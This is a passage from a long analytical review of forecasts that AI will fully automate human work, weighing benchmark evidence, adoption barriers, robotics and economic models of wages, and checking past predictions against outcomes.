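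Even so, the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients, physical work or results that take a long time to judge. Forecasters can fairly reply that the designers excluded these projects because they are hard to grade, which doesn't show that AI would fail at them. But AI's failures on the included projects were often the kind that would matter in a job. When one brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human ones, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%.

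The index also casts doubt on using time horizons to forecast the automation of jobs. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but on these projects AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. If length doesn't predict difficulty in this kind of work, a horizon of a month or a year in software is weak evidence of when AI could replace a designer.

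### Whether other office work will follow software

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay that drew more than 55 million views in about a day. Shumer had watched AI go from a helpful tool to something that "does my job better than I do", and he predicted that lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals would soon have the same experience. AI companies were saying this would take one to five years, and he thought it would probably take less. He wrote that software came first because AI companies worked on it first, hoping that AI that writes good code would help them build better AI.

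In a rebuttal for Fortune magazine, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Kahn (2026) gives another reason why software came first. Computers can check code. Very bad code won't run, and programmers can write automatic tests to catch many other faults. Companies can therefore train models on code with automatic marking, as they do in mathematics. "There are no compilers for law," Kahn writes, and nobody can be sure how good a marketing campaign is until customers see it. Kahn is not sceptical about AI in general, and wrote a book that predicted it would transform office work by 2029.

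Kahn's argument that companies relying on automatic checks might send out poor work in a third of cases is weaker. It is based on GDPval, where the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. But disagreement isn't an error rate, because two experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so by Kahn's reasoning human checkers would be almost as unreliable as the automated one.

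Shumer's side can also answer the main point, because AI companies pay firms such as Mercor to recruit lawyers, doctors and accountants to grade AI's work where a computer can't. No program can reliably mark an animation or a floor plan, yet the Remote Labor Index shows fast progress on projects like these. Progress outside software may therefore be slower than in software but still fairly fast. The feedback loop that Patel expects might also produce models that learn well without automatic marking.

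Kahn's argument undermines Shumer's date. Experience with software is good evidence about work that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence that AI will replace lawyers within a year or two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, added that Shumer cited METR's trend without mentioning that it refers to tasks on which AI succeeds only half the time, a rate few law firms would accept from a lawyer.

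### How fast employers could adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products, and argue that use of AI can spread only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did.

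*Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (Cappelli, 2026) describes the obstacles inside a firm. Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, compares workplaces before and after AI arrives. The largest cost is the time staff spend fitting the system to the organisation and keeping it up to date. Most of that cost comes at the start, while the savings are uncertain and come years later, so finance directors are reluctant to pay. Small savings of time are also hard to turn into job cuts. If AI takes over the reports that fill 20% of a school principal's week, the school still needs a principal for the other 80%. Cappelli's colleagues found that three-quarters of the public companies whose use of AI they could trace had gained little from it, and that only 5% used it systematically.

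Forecasters reply that these costs apply to tools and not to AI workers. A new employee can start without the company rebuilding its computer systems, because she reads the files, asks colleagues how things work and improves when they correct her. AI that could do the same would need far less preparation, and it could carry out much of the reorganisation itself. Companies could then add AI workers much faster than factories added electric motors.

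Some adoption has already been fast. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of the decisions about removing content at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. One company owns the whole system there and can usually reverse a mistake easily. An American hospital, by contrast, needs new approval each time a developer retrains a model, and its insurer may refuse to cover the result. In 2024, seven years after CheXNet, only about 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

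The strength of the reply depends on whether AI learns to work like a new employee, and even Patel thinks current models can't learn on the job. Until they can, earlier technologies remain a good guide, and they make full automation within five years look very unlikely. The objection is weaker against a date such as 2040, because the comparison with electricity no longer holds if machines can reorganise the workplace themselves. Laws and insurance would still slow adoption, and full automation would come only when the slowest industry had automated.

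### When partial automation is cheaper

An employer who could automate a task completely may still find it cheaper to automate only part of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a firm's choice of how accurate to make its AI. More accuracy saves more human work, but each improvement takes much more data and computing power than the last, so the cost climbs steeply. The firm should stop when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the wages it would save.

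Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much work the AI saves. They assume that the time a person needs is proportional to the uncertainty left after the AI's help. If a worker has to choose between two equally likely answers, such as whether a part is sound or faulty, the uncertainty without help is one bit. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the remaining uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 0.47 bits at 90% accuracy, which reduces the worker's time by about 53%, and 0.08 bits at 99%, which reduces it by about 92%.

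The table applies this idea to made-up costs. Human work on the task costs each firm $100,000 a year, cutting the AI's errors by 90% quadruples its cost, and at 99.9% accuracy nobody needs to check the results.

| AI accuracy | Cost of the AI | Human work left | Total for one firm alone | Total per firm if 10 share the AI | Total per firm if 100 share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
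| 90% | $10,000 | $47,000 | $57,000 | $48,000 | $47,100 |
| 99% | $40,000 | $8,000 | **$48,000** | **$12,000** | $8,400 |
| 99.9% | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $16,000 | **$1,600** |

A firm that pays the full cost of the AI itself should stop at 99% automation and keep some human work. Complete automation would cost it more than using no AI at all. But if 100 firms share the cost, complete automation becomes the cheapest choice.

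Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about how accurately each task has to be done. In the model, it was worth it for firms acting alone to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. When a supplier sold one system to the whole economy, that share rose sharply, and firms that adopted AI typically automated most of the task.

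Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the lasting outcome. Their results support this better for a single firm than for shared systems, which are mostly what AI companies sell. They also estimate the cost of accuracy with present methods, so they can't rule out that a better method will make the last few per cent of accuracy cheap. Still, a task that AI does almost entirely is not fully automated, and the remainder may keep a person employed.

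The cost of failures also matters. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. It succeeded on 15.8% of them, so each acceptable result could have cost as much as $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers' projects. The true figure was probably lower, since many projects would not have used the whole budget. But a client would also have had to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

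### Physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. AI beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, but robots have long struggled with tasks like clearing a cluttered table, which most adults can do without thinking. One explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas mathematics is very recent. Almost everyone is therefore good at moving around, but mathematical ability varies greatly, and a machine can overtake most people without being very good at mathematics.

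Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score about 19,000 work tasks on how easy they would be to automate. A task counted as easier if people differ widely in how well they do it, if there is plenty of digital data about it and if it needs little knowledge that people can't put into words. The scoring also considered how far the brain's built-in methods outperform those of AI. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as least exposed. The scores are predictions from theory, and Schaal did not test any robots.

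Past forecasts about robots give reason for caution. Cappelli recalls that the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots that were supposed to do the housework soon, and that forecasters in the 2010s expected truck drivers to be obsolete as early as 2019. In late 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive most trucks. Erdil's modest forecast for 2027, that robots will be able to fold laundry, suggests how limited they still are.

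Radiology also depends on physical work, since somebody has to position the patient and take the scan. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists who do this, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Software that makes reading scans cheaper may increase demand for these technologists.

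Forecasters can accept all of this and still expect full automation. Schaal took the theory from Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. The paradox predicts the order in which machines will learn different kinds of work, but they could still learn all of them. Robots can also share skills, as other AI systems can. But language models were trained on an enormous amount of text from the internet, and no comparable record exists of how hands feel their way around a pipe. For now, this lack of data is among the best reasons to doubt early dates for full automation, though it doesn't affect forecasts about office work.

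### Forecasters with something to sell

Many people who predict full automation would profit if others believed them. Cappelli describes a familiar cycle in which scientists imagine what an invention might do and vendors then "push the claims hard", without asking what it will cost or whether anyone needs it. A forecast of rapid automation can attract investors and make employers afraid of falling behind. Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" and noted that Shumer had earlier made exaggerated claims about a model of his own.

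The charge is a good reason not to take a seller's word. If a company would announce that its AI can do professional work whether or not that was true, the announcement is no evidence either way. A reader who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true beforehand should still give it 30%. Lowering that to 5% because the speaker is selling something would be a mistake, since sellers also announce things that are true.

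OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work, yet even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. The page also says the model helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics, a claim for which mathematicians can check the proofs, whatever OpenAI stands to gain.

Critics of the forecasts also have interests. Jeff Chang, who dismisses the idea that AI could replace radiologists, co-founded a company that sells them AI tools. Jones runs training programmes for hospital workers, including imaging technologists, and so benefits from the view that such workers are scarce. These interests don't make either of them wrong, and the figures on radiologists' jobs and pay come from other people.

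This objection matters most where outsiders can't check the evidence. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic is more credible than a press release, but readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

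## The objection that forecasters get the economics of labour wrong

Even if AI advances and spreads as quickly as the forecasters expect, many economists would still doubt that people will run out of paid work, because past automation came with rising pay and plenty of jobs. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Economists have good explanations for this record, but most of those explanations depend on people still doing some of the work.

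### Lump of labour

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the assumption that the amount of work to do is fixed, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. But when machines make something cheaper, people usually buy more of it. The extra sales may or may not create enough work to replace the labour saved.

A simple calculation shows how productivity gains affect employment. Suppose each worker produces *g* times as much as before, and competition cuts the price to 1/*g* of what it was. If demand has elasticity *e*, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about *e*%, so sales grow by a factor of *g*^*e*. Each unit takes 1/*g* as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1).

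If productivity doubles, the results are:

- With *e* = 1.5, employment changes by 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, a rise of 41%.
- With *e* = 1, employment stays the same.
- With *e* = 0.5, employment changes by 2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71, a fall of 29%.

Demand for bread probably has a low elasticity, because people who already have enough don't eat twice as much when the price halves. Demand for medical scans seems more elastic, since doctors ordered many more once digital images made scans quicker.

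The calculation is too optimistic when labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up half the price, doubling productivity cuts the price by only 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54%, and employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%.

Even so, an industry can lose jobs without the whole economy losing them. People who save money on bread spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere, some of it in new occupations. Smith points out that nobody worked in "digital media marketing" in 1950. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment just because AI will do many of today's tasks therefore commits the fallacy.

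The calculation assumes that each unit still takes some labour, so it doesn't apply under full automation. Once machines do everything, no labour is needed however many units are sold. Letting *g* grow without limit doesn't make the formula fit this case. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would then predict infinitely many jobs, which is absurd because the price can't fall below the cost of running the machines.

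New industries wouldn't create jobs for people if machines could do the new work more cheaply. The economist Anton Korinek says in the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because people were the bottleneck. A forecaster can agree that the amount of work has no limit and still expect machines to do all of it.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

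Any job with bottleneck tasks has a limit like the one on how many patients a radiologist could handle. If AI saves a share *s* of a worker's time, and she spends all of it on her remaining tasks, her output rises to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times what it was.

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Maximum output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour |

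Bottlenecks keep some people in work, but not necessarily many. If AI does 90% of a job and output per worker rises tenfold, a demand elasticity of 0.5 implies that employment falls by 68%.

Machines can also make the remaining workers more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer named a model after the O-rings, the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In his model, one bad part can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the different tasks multiply. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to AI. Suppose a job has ten tasks and a worker gets each one right 95% of the time. The product then comes out right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now a machine takes over five of the tasks and gets each right 99% of the time. The worker has twice as long for each of the other five and gets each right 98%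 of the time. The product now comes out right 86% of the time, and a mistake by the worker would spoil something more valuable than before.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. When tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores will exaggerate job losses because they add the tasks up as if they were separate. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly, so a job could stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the paper against the idea that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, will collapse. But Gans and Goldfarb's result depends on the worker having something left to concentrate on, which she won't if the machine takes all ten tasks.

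Economists apply the same reasoning, which they call weak links, to whole economies. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete by now.

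In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines did part of the economy's work infinitely well and everything else stayed the same, GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Here *s* is that work's share of GDP, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − *s*). Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3.

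| Work that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| Everything | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The result depends heavily on σ, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of the work became free. The formula also leaves out people who change jobs. If office workers replaced by AI became nurses and builders, the economy would have more of what it was short of, and GDP would rise further.

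The last few per cent of tasks matter most for growth. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people must always do 5% of the work, which they suggest could include looking after a confused dementia patient through the night or rewiring a renovated building. Growth would explode if machines could do everything, but in this economy it would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

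Automating the last few tasks would also reverse the division of income. In a simulation where machines can never do 3% of tasks, the share of income going to owners of capital falls towards zero and workers receive nearly all income, because everything machines make becomes so cheap that people spend almost all their money on what only people can do. In a simulation of full automation, capital's share rises to 100%.

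That result requires machines to be so productive that people are the scarce input. Korinek expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse suddenly. The collapse could happen before machines do everything. If people crowd into the few remaining tasks faster than machines can expand the rest of the economy, employers will no longer have to compete for workers.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links. The argument is convincing for as long as people still have to do some of the tasks, but it doesn't show that machines will never learn to do those tasks. Judging whether they will requires evidence about robots, reliability and learning on the job, and economists have no special expertise in these.

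### Comparative advantage

Smith makes the bolder argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a worse producer can still gain by doing what it is least bad at, as long as the better producer's capacity is limited. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because their time is worth more spent on deals than on typing.

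In Smith's main example, an AI that uses one unit of computing power for an hour can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. If there is only one unit of computing power and the doctor has no other work, the choice is:

| | Value from the AI | Value from the doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sees the patient | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
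| The AI does engineering and the doctor sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that if AI made society extremely rich, patients might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

But an employer will never pay a worker more than it would cost to replace her. The doctor does in an hour what the AI does in 12 minutes, so replacing her takes a fifth of a unit of computing power. While a unit can earn $2,000 in engineering, replacing her costs $400, and her job is safe. If companies build so many chips that the best use for one more unit brings in only $50, replacing her costs $10, and no hospital would pay her more than $10 an hour for the same work. That would be too little to live on, even if she still had a comparative advantage in medicine.

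Smith replies that computing power will not become cheap in this way, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI. He is right if new uses appear faster than new chips, and the doctor's pay could then rise for a long time. But comparative advantage alone doesn't determine which will grow faster.

Smith also acknowledges that the argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy doesn't qualify, because people need energy too. Horses were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but they took up city land and people's time, which had become more valuable for other purposes, so their owners had them slaughtered. Smith doubts that governments would let data centres use so much energy that people couldn't afford food, and he favours laws to prevent it. People's living standards would then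 depend partly on those laws.

Matthew Barnett, now at Mechanize, develops this worry in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. If AGI can do any job, adding more of it affects wages much as adding workers would. Suppose, with made-up exponents, that output is proportional to *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1, where *L* is labour including AGI, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The wage equals the value of what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to *L*^−0.4 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, output grows about 500-fold, but the wage is multiplied by 1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5, so it roughly halves.

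Better technology could cancel this out. In the example, a doubling of productivity would be enough, and Barnett thinks innovation may keep wages up for many years. But it can't do so for ever, because growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which looks physically impossible. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AGI would remove that limit, since machines don't need food. Barnett's mechanism is sound, but it supports claims about the distant future much better than claims about the next 20 years. He guessed a one-in-three chance of such a collapse within those 20 years.

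Comparative advantage can also fail within a single firm, where a person can lose work that she does more cheaply than AI. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI that carries out several consecutive steps without a person. Suppose a person could do the middle step for $6 and the AI for $10. If each of the two handovers costs $3, using the person costs $12 in total, so the firm leaves the step to the AI.

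### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest account of what would happen to wages after AGI. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work with suitable machines, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He doesn't argue that either assumption will come true by a particular date.

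Before AGI, computers need people to be useful, so a shortage of people holds back the whole economy. After AGI, a worker adds as much to output as the compute that could do her job. In the simplest case, total output is *A* × (*Q* + *cH*), where *A* is the value that one unit of compute produces, *Q* is the supply of compute, *c* is the compute needed to replace one worker, and *H* is the number of workers. Each worker earns *A* × *c*, the value of the compute she saves.

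Suppose that there are 100 workers, that replacing each of them takes ten units of compute, and that a unit produces $5,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |
| 999,000 | $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Workers in this economy don't become poorer, but nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute. As the supply of compute grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

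Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine. As compute grew, the economy would have ever more engineering but the same amount of medicine, and people would pay more and more to see a doctor. At some point it would make sense to use AI for medicine too. The same would happen to any bottleneck work, which Restrepo defines as work that has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing.

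People alone might still do what he calls supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include crafts, hospitality, court work and perhaps academic economics. But pay for this work also stays below the cost of automating it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

More surprisingly, total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo imagines some workers, a representative sample of all skills, moving to a zone without AGI and producing things in the old way. They could earn their old wages there. If that were more than they could earn outside, workers in a competitive economy would already be producing that way. Total wages outside must therefore be at least as high.

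This applies only to wages as a whole, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needed farmland, its inhabitants would have to outbid the owners of AI for it, and the argument would fail for the reason that worries Barnett. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy. He shows that wages and rents together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

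The path to this outcome depends on the main constraint on automation. If that is chips, companies automate gradually, people move to other tasks and total wages rise throughout. If it is the need for new software, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly. Workers could earn very high pay for years while AI still can't do their last remaining task, then lose the extra pay as soon as it can.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run. When full automation occurs in their model, the final stretch is slow because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% did.

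### Whether economists assume AGI away

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks many economists dismiss AGI as science fiction. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that even those who do consider it often hold contradictory beliefs. They believe that a larger workforce finds new things to do, so labour keeps its value. They also believe that when a product sells well, manufacturers make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply. AGI would be both a workforce and a manufactured product, so the first belief implies that its price will stay high and the second implies that it will fall.

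Byrnes answers that supply and demand for AI labour would each keep growing in response to the other. Companies would profit from building more chips and robots whenever AI labour was expensive, and AI entrepreneurs would profit from finding new uses for it whenever it was cheap. The world economy might then grow by far more than 100% a year. Byrnes thinks such growth follows from economists' own principles, though most economists consider it absurd because it has never happened.

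Human wages would depend on whether supply or demand moved faster. Byrnes guesses, from how much calculation a brain does, that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. If so, people could earn no more than that for the same work. The economy could have plenty of jobs, as economists predict, with none going to people. In the comments on the article, one reader imagined an economy with 100 AIs for every person. If every AI had a job and no human did, unemployment would be only about 1%.

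The charge is partly true. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* called publishing academic papers on transformative AI "a nightmare", saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and editors avoid risk. But that is one person's experience, and Restrepo, Korinek, and Jones and Tonetti all study economies in which machines can do everything. In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian praised Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. The charge is fairer against anyone who uses results about partial automation, such as those from the O-ring model, to dismiss forecasts of full automation.

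Economists who accept the premise have several answers to the worry that people would have no way to earn a living. One is that customers will still want a person to provide some services. Computers have been unbeatable at chess for years, but chess tournaments are still mostly played between people. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, raises the possibility that this "relational sector" will stay scarce.

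Restrepo doubts that people would still choose human workers over much better AI. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. He is probably right about medicine, but a small exception elsewhere would change his result. If people in the last row of the table above insisted on spending 5% of the $5 billion on services from other people, the 100 workers would share $250 million, or $2.5 million each, and the labour share would never fall below 5%. Such a preference is plausible, since people already pay a lot to watch human athletes and musicians.

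Byrnes objects that the customers need a source of income. If people could earn money only by serving each other, they would run out of it as they bought goods from the owners of AI. The first answer therefore works only if enough people own something besides their labour.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but still leave most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. How a household fares would depend largely on what it owns. A household with $20,000 in shares that pay 3% receives $600 a year, and if that income grew a hundredfold, it would receive $60,000. A household with no shares would still receive nothing from them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Either proposal could prevent poverty,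 but most people would no longer live on wages.

Others answer that shortages of chips and energy will keep people in work. Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of the most advanced AI agents at once. That is far fewer than the world's billions of workers, so advanced AI will be scarce for some time. The same chips could, however, run billions of copies of simpler models. Smith says that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The rising cost also weakens Byrnes's prediction of explosive growth, because it shows that chip factories have bottlenecks of their own.

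But the shortage of computing power may not last. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years. The figure comes from tests in mathematics, science and games, and costs may fall more slowly for ordinary jobs. The shortage is a good reason to expect people to keep working through the early years of AGI, but it may not keep wages high indefinitely.

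### Slow growth and weak demand for labour

Economists who invoke comparative advantage are arguing about the future, whereas Aaron Benanav, a historian of work and unemployment, thinks automation theorists have misunderstood the recent past. In an essay for New Left Review, written before the 2020 American election, he describes a theory shared by Silicon Valley executives, centrist politicians and some socialists. They believe that machines are already displacing workers, that a largely automated society is therefore close, that it could be a disaster because most people must work to live, and that only a universal basic income can prevent that disaster.

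Benanav accepts that many workers struggle to find good jobs, but blames slow economic growth. Employment growth is roughly output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output grows by 4% a year and output per worker by 3%, employment grows by about 1%. If the two rates fall to 1% and 1.5%, employment shrinks by about 0.5% a year, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before. The cause is the slowdown in output growth, but a theorist who saw only the shrinking employment might blame machines.

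If machines were rapidly replacing people across the economy, output per worker should be rising unusually fast. So a weak job market is poor evidence that full automation has begun if productivity growth is slow.

Some of Benanav's other evidence has aged badly. He made fun of robots that couldn't open doors and self-driving cars that still needed human help, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. His fast-food example holds up better. When San Francisco considered a higher minimum wage, billboards went up with threats to replace workers with touchscreens, but many European restaurants already had both touchscreens and workers, who were often better paid than their American counterparts.

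Benanav's argument counts against forecasters who present years of stagnant wages and scarce jobs as the first stage of full automation, because it implies that those problems would have arisen even if AI had never improved. It doesn't show what more capable AI will do, since an economy can grow slowly for decades for reasons unrelated to machines and still automate quickly later.

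## How the forecasts compare with past predictions, expert surveys and jobs data

Economic models can't predict whether or when machines will learn the last tasks, so people judge the forecasts by how earlier predictions turned out, what experts expect, and whether AI is already taking jobs. This evidence counts heavily against the earliest dates for full automation, but much less against later dates than sceptics tend to assume.

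### The record of predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 machines were still far from able to do so. Simon did not predict mass unemployment, because he expected people to keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They suggested that the high-risk jobs could be automated within perhaps a decade or two, but said they were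 not estimating how many would actually be automated.

Many people nevertheless read the figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since then, so that forecast would have been wrong. The estimate could still be right, because a job can be automatable without anyone automating it. In 2016, economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made a better criticism. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and put the figure at 9%.

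Dario Amodei's predictions are easier to check. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. Neither happened on time across the software industry. That autumn he said the first had come true for many teams at Anthropic, which suggests he had generalized from his own company to the industry. In May 2025 he said half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. That had not happened after one year, but the forecast runs until 2030. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about white-collar tasks runs until 2027.

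Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant. An OpenAI model solved one of the problems the following autumn. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had also expected such a result to be among the last of 39 tasks AI would achieve.

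The same panel underestimated AI progress in software. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasts from an earlier round were further off. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached, on one set of problems, the coding score that experts expected for the end of 2030.

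| Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | Wrong |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of US jobs highly automatable | No firm date | Not a forecast of job losses |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong about timing, and the advice was bad |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, roughly right for parts of Anthropic |
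| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | 2026 to 2030 | Earliest date missed, otherwise open |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI does most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Expert panel, 2025: 60% chance of AI cracking a Millennium Prize problem | 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | End of 2026 | Nearly reached by May |

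The predictions that came true early are about work whose answers a computer can check, while most of those that failed are about jobs or about everything people do. This is only a rough pattern, because the list is short and omits many predictions. But it fits the objection that forecasters confuse what AI can do with what it will replace. AI researchers have also been too optimistic about some tasks. Grace and colleagues asked them about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the 2023 group gave later dates for 15 of them.

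The failed forecasts of Simon and his successors don't show that such forecasts will always be wrong. Full automation can happen only once, so every forecast of an earlier date must fail, whether it happens in 2035, in 2300 or never. Someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who thinks it will never happen would both have expected Simon to be wrong, so his failure can't help to decide which of them is right.

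A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it hasn't happened in *n* years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting the 61 years since Simon's prediction, the rule gives a 10/72, or about 14%, chance of full automation in the next ten years. Counting from 1760, around the start of the Industrial Revolution, it gives about 4%. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both depend on an arbitrary starting date and ignore everything known about AI. But even though past predictions have all failed, the chance may still be large enough to take seriously.

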